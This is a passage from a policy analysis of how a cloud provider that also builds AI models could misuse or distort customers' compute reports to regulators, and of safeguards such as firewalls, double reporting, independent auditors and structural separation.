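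US telephone companies have been under a ban of this kind since 1996. Under section 222(b) of the Communications Act, a carrier that obtains proprietary information from another carrier to provide a telecommunications service may use it only for that purpose and "shall not use such information for its own marketing efforts". Verizon broke this law when it used rivals' requests to transfer phone numbers to identify customers to win back.

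The Verizon case shows that such a ban can work quickly. Cable companies complained in February 2008 and won that June. But the case was close, because the regulator's own staff had recommended rejecting the complaint. Verizon argued that the law protected only information a carrier received to provide its own service, and that these requests helped a rival provide one. The regulator and the appeals court read the law more broadly. A ban for cloud providers should explicitly cover information the provider observes, such as chip-hours, as well as information the customer hands over.

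The cable companies could also find out what Verizon was doing because it contacted the departing customers. Anthropic wouldn't have that advantage. If Google brought forward a Gemini release after seeing activity drop on a rival's cluster, no customer would receive a letter that could alert the rival.

Amazon's dealings with the sellers on its European marketplace are closer to the cloud case, since Amazon both hosts the sellers and competes with them. In November 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using sellers' private data. Employees could see much of it, and it also went into the software that helped Amazon decide what to offer and at what price. In December 2022 the Commission made a set of promises by Amazon legally binding, without ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

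Amazon promised not to use private data about sellers' activities, including their sales, stock and visitor numbers, in the retail business that competes with them. Neither its employees nor its software may use this data, whether it is combined across sellers or about individual ones. The promise lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors compliance and reports to the European Commission. The Commission could fine Amazon up to 10% of its yearly worldwide revenue for a breach.

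Including totals was sensible because a total can reveal one company's business. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2020 that Amazon staff had got around an internal ban by requesting combined figures for products that had only one or two sellers. For one car-boot organiser, nearly all the sales in the "combined" figure came from a single company. Cloud providers have few very large AI customers, so if Google's planners saw only a total for TPU rentals to outside developers, most of it might still come from Anthropic.

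It is hard to know how well Amazon has kept its promise, because the trustee doesn't report to the public. That is a weakness in a safeguard meant to reassure rivals that the barrier works.

### Whether European law already protects Google's customers

The European Union made much the same idea a general rule in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using private data that they provide or generate on its platform, including data it can infer from their commercial activities. The ban would probably cover a cloud customer's record of chip-hours, which Google's standard terms seem to leave unprotected.

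But the ban applies only to services that the Commission has designated. For Google's parent, Alphabet, these include Search, Android and YouTube, but not Google Cloud.

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing. Two of them ended on 8 December 2026, when the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The two services are the first cloud services designated under the DMA and have six months to comply. A Commission official explained that the two companies may not use information from services hosted on their clouds to compete with third parties, Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*.

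The third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing, is still open, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May lists the investigation's main subjects as links between clouds, business users' access to data, bundling and one-sided contracts. The investigation may lead the Commission to change the duties. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, notes that the DMA's drafters wrote few of its articles with cloud services in mind.

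Google Cloud was not designated under the DMA, partly because of how the law measures importance. A service normally qualifies by size, and one of the tests is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mostly to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. AWS and Azure didn't meet the numerical tests either, but the Commission can also designate a service after investigating its market position, and it chose to investigate these two because they are the largest. Kirkwood puts Google Cloud at about 14% of the world market, against 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure.

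*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Microsoft criticised the regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft obviously wants its competitor to face the same burden, but it has a point. A provider's share of the cloud market is a poor guide to how much it can learn about rival AI developers, because most of that market has nothing to do with training AI models. Google's conflict of interest comes from renting TPUs to companies that compete with Gemini, and it would be just as serious if Google Cloud were half the size.

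Anthropic rents from all three companies, so its protection is uneven. From June 2027, the DMA will prohibit Amazon and Microsoft, but not Google, from using Anthropic's private cloud data against it. Amazon has said it will appeal, though an appeal doesn't by itself suspend the prohibition. The DMA protects business users established in the EU and services offered to people there, so it may be of little help to a developer that trains models in Ohio for American customers.

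The European Data Act does cover Google Cloud, because it requires every cloud provider, whatever its size, to help customers switch. This makes a developer's threat to leave somewhat more believable, but it doesn't ensure that the developer could get 50,000 chips elsewhere.

### Double reporting

Under double reporting, the customer would send the full training report directly to BIS, and the provider would confirm only the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates of use. The customer would not have to show its report to the provider, which could not misuse details it never received.

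Double reporting would also spare the provider from having to certify facts it cannot check, which the 2024 proposed rule would require. The provider has little reason to misreport chip-hours, because it bills the customer for the same hours.

Tax authorities have long used this method. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers fail to report about 6% of income such as interest and dividends, which banks and companies also report, and about 55% of income with little or no outside reporting. People who earn these two kinds of income differ in other ways, so outside reporting doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people are more honest when they know someone else is reporting the same number.

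The same pressure would make it harder for a provider to avoid reporting a favoured customer. If the provider confirmed 20 million chip-hours and BIS had no report from the customer, BIS would know to question the customer. If the customer filed and the provider didn't, the provider would have to explain why. A rival that a provider had singled out could also give its own account from the start.

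But the match only tests chip-hours, so a customer could admit to renting the chips and say it had used most of them to answer users' questions. BIS couldn't disprove this from the provider's confirmation. In a suspicious case, BIS could ask the provider for power readings, though this would give the provider a reason to look more closely at a rival's work. That seems acceptable if BIS makes the request and limits what the provider looks at.

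BIS may also struggle to punish a foreign developer that files a false report or none. The simplest answer is to make filing a condition of the rental contract, so that a customer that refuses loses access to the chips, a threat that anyone in the middle of a training run would take seriously. However, the provider would have to cut off its own customer, and it might find reasons to delay if that customer were large. BIS should therefore set the deadline and order the cutoff.

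### An independent auditor or clearing house

An outside auditor would review the provider's decisions by comparing bills with reports for a sample of large customers, including some for whom the provider had filed nothing. It could also check whether rivals had to answer more questions than other customers, and whether anyone from the model team had opened the compliance records. An audit would help with every distortion except the omission of the provider's own training, and would help with that too if the auditor were allowed to examine that training.

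Auditing customer reports is harder than running the laboratory tests that BIS requires for some chip sales to China. A chip's performance doesn't depend on who tests it, whereas an auditor would have to assess a company's reasons using records that the company had kept.

Financial auditors have also faced conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, to the companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect auditors.

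The record since then is mixed. Corrections to published accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell, although other parts of the law may explain some of the decline. In 2023 the board's inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so this figure overstates the rate across all audits. Congress also left one conflict of interest in place, since companies still pay their own auditors.

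An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this last conflict matters a good deal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

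Under the same arrangement for the cloud, BIS would choose Google's auditor and pay it from a levy on all providers. Finding a suitable firm would be harder, because it would need people who understand TPU records, and most of them work for Google or its rivals. Several of the largest accounting firms also earn money helping businesses use Google Cloud, so a ban on other services would exclude some obvious candidates.

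Every provider would report each large customer's chip-hours to a clearing house, which would add them up. This would catch a developer that split a training run between Google and Amazon, which neither provider could detect alone. It would also avoid the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim raised, because the providers would never see each other's records.

The US telephone system again offers a precedent. An independent administrator assigns blocks of numbers to competing phone companies. It may not be an affiliate of any of them, and a 10% shareholding is enough to make it one. In 1999 Lockheed Martin, then the administrator, sold that business because it was about to buy a satellite carrier. By the same test, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would disqualify Google from handling other AI developers' records.

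A clearing house would put every large developer's computing records in one place, so a foreign intelligence service could learn more from one break-in there than from several at individual providers. BIS could avoid the need for another institution by adding up the records itself, if it had the staff and could protect the data.

### The provider's own training on the same form

Equal reporting would require Google to file the same form for Gemini that customers file for their models, with the same trigger and deadline. It is the only one of these measures designed to include Google's own training in the reports.

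Google would have to tell the government when its own training run was due to finish, so it would also want the reporting form to be short and officials to keep the information secret. That wouldn't stop Google from using a rival's data, but it would make Google more likely to object if officials handled the reports carelessly.

The reporting duty shouldn't fall only on companies that rent out chips. Otherwise Google would report Gemini while a developer with its own data centres and no cloud customers reported nothing. BIS's September 2024 proposal would have avoided this by covering in-house training generally. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The emergency powers behind the separate 2024 know-your-customer proposal are aimed at foreign threats, so they would be a poor basis for reports on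 Google.

Google's answers about its own chip use are hard to check because there is no customer's bill to compare them with. An auditor could take the number of TPUs delivered to Google's data centres and subtract those rented to customers. The remainder would be the most Google could have used itself, though it would include the chips that run Search and other products.

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange have a similar problem, because each enforces listing rules on companies that include its own parent. Both must therefore send the US securities regulator regular reports on how they supervise their parent's shares, and have an independent accounting firm review the parent's compliance with the listing rules every year. They have worked this way for about two decades. Their problem is easier than Google's, because outsiders can see a listed company's share price and accounts and could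 notice special treatment, but they can't see a Gemini training run.

### Separating the cloud business from model development

The most drastic remedy is to split Google Cloud and Gemini into separately owned companies. The cloud company would then have the same advantages as CoreWeave, which has no models of its own, and Gemini's developer would become a customer like the others.

In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argues that regulators find it very hard to police how a company treats rivals that depend on it, because the company knows far more than the regulators do and has a lasting reason to cheat. Separating the platform from the business that competes with those rivals removes that reason. The argument applies particularly well to a company's in-house use of its rivals' data, since a rival may never be able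 to prove that it happened.

There are several arguments against making Google's cloud business a separate company. Google designs TPUs with its own models in mind, and its customers benefit from what it learns by training Gemini on the chips. A separate cloud company might design worse chips and would have less experience of what a large training run looks like. It would also be more tempted not to report Anthropic, whose payments are a much larger share of Google Cloud's revenue than of Alphabet's.

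Separating Google's cloud business from Gemini's developer wouldn't automatically put Gemini in the reports either. The developer would be an American customer, so the 2024 proposed rule would exempt it unless the account belonged to Google DeepMind, which is a British company.

Owners can also find ways around a separation. In 1906 Congress banned American railways from carrying most goods they produced or owned, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over a rival's. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it held shares. A law that separated Google Cloud from Gemini but didn't cover shareholdings could leave the cloud company owning 13.4% of Anthropic.

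Britain tried a milder form with BT, which owned most of the country's telephone lines and competed with the broadband companies that rented them. In 2006 BT moved the lines into a division called Openreach, with its own staff and a duty to treat all broadband companies equally. The number of lines that rivals ran with their own equipment rose from about 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than 5 million three years later, helped by lower prices. But a decade after Openreach was created, the regulator concluded that BT still had too much influence over its investment decisions. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though BT still owns it.

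Breaking up Google looks out of proportion if the only aim is fair reports on perhaps ten training runs a year. Competition authorities might have better reasons to do it, such as Google's power to decide who gets scarce chips. An arrangement like the early Openreach, with separate staff and a duty of equal treatment, is more realistic. In practice, it would be a stronger version of the internal barrier.

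### One tenant under three safeguards

Suppose a revised rule combined the fixed trigger, the barrier and double reporting. Starting on 1 June, Sundvik AI rents 50,000 Ironwood chips in Ohio for 60 days from a provider that has its own chatbot. The Danish bank rents an identical cluster on the same day.

Each customer uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day, so both pass the trigger of 6 million on 6 June. The billing system sends BIS a notice about each, with a copy to the customer. Nobody at the provider has to decide whether to believe Sundvik's explanation or whether to give the bank the benefit of the doubt.

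Sundvik has 15 days to file its own report with BIS, which the provider does not see. On 20 June it reports that it began training a model on 16 June, using 48,000 of the chips and 8-bit numbers, and expects to finish on 11 July. At 40% utilisation, 25 days of training would take about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Sundvik also discloses a security breach from the previous year.

When the contract ends on 30 July, the provider confirms that Sundvik used 72 million chip-hours. The training Sundvik reported accounts for 28.8 million of them, and Sundvik says it used the rest to serve users and run experiments. These figures are consistent, but they don't rule out that Sundvik understated its training. If it had trained on every chip for the whole 60 days at the same utilisation, it would have performed about 4.8 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times what it reported. BIS would have to decide whether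 to ask for more evidence.

The provider has had no chance to report Sundvik early or to spare the bank, but it can still learn something. On 10 July a support engineer repairing a network fault sees one enormous job on Sundvik's chips, and nothing physically prevents the engineer from mentioning it to a friend on the chatbot team. The barrier makes that illegal, but Sundvik would probably never find out.

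Over the same 25 days, the provider is training its next chatbot on 100,000 Ironwood chips. At 40% utilisation this takes about 4 × 10^26 operations, twice as many as Sundvik reported. Because the provider has no customer for this work, the billing system sends no notice and nobody files a form, so BIS knows about only the smaller run. The three safeguards together do nothing to correct this distortion, and only a duty to report the provider's own training would.

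### Safeguards against distortions

The table assumes that each safeguard operates alone.

| Safeguard | Reporting a rival too readily | Sparing a valuable tenant | Using the data in-house | Leaving out its own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger with automatic filing | Prevents it for training reports, but not for identity checks | Largely prevents it, unless the tenant splits its accounts | No effect | No effect |
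| Internal barrier and legal ban on other uses | Helps a little, since extra questions bring less benefit | No effect | Helps, but breaches are hard to detect | No effect |
| Double reporting | Helps, because the rival gives its own account | Helps, because a missing report shows up | Protects the customer's plans, but not its chip-hours | No effect |
| Independent auditor | Helps, if it compares how the provider treats different customers | Helps, if it samples customers the provider didn't report | Helps a little, through access records | Helps only if it may inspect in-house use |
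| Clearing house | No effect | Helps when the tenant also uses other clouds | No effect | No effect |
| Same form for the provider's own training | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Corrects it, if someone can check the figures |
| Separate ownership of cloud and models | Removes most of the motive | May make it worse | Removes most of the motive | Corrects it only if the rule covers American customers |
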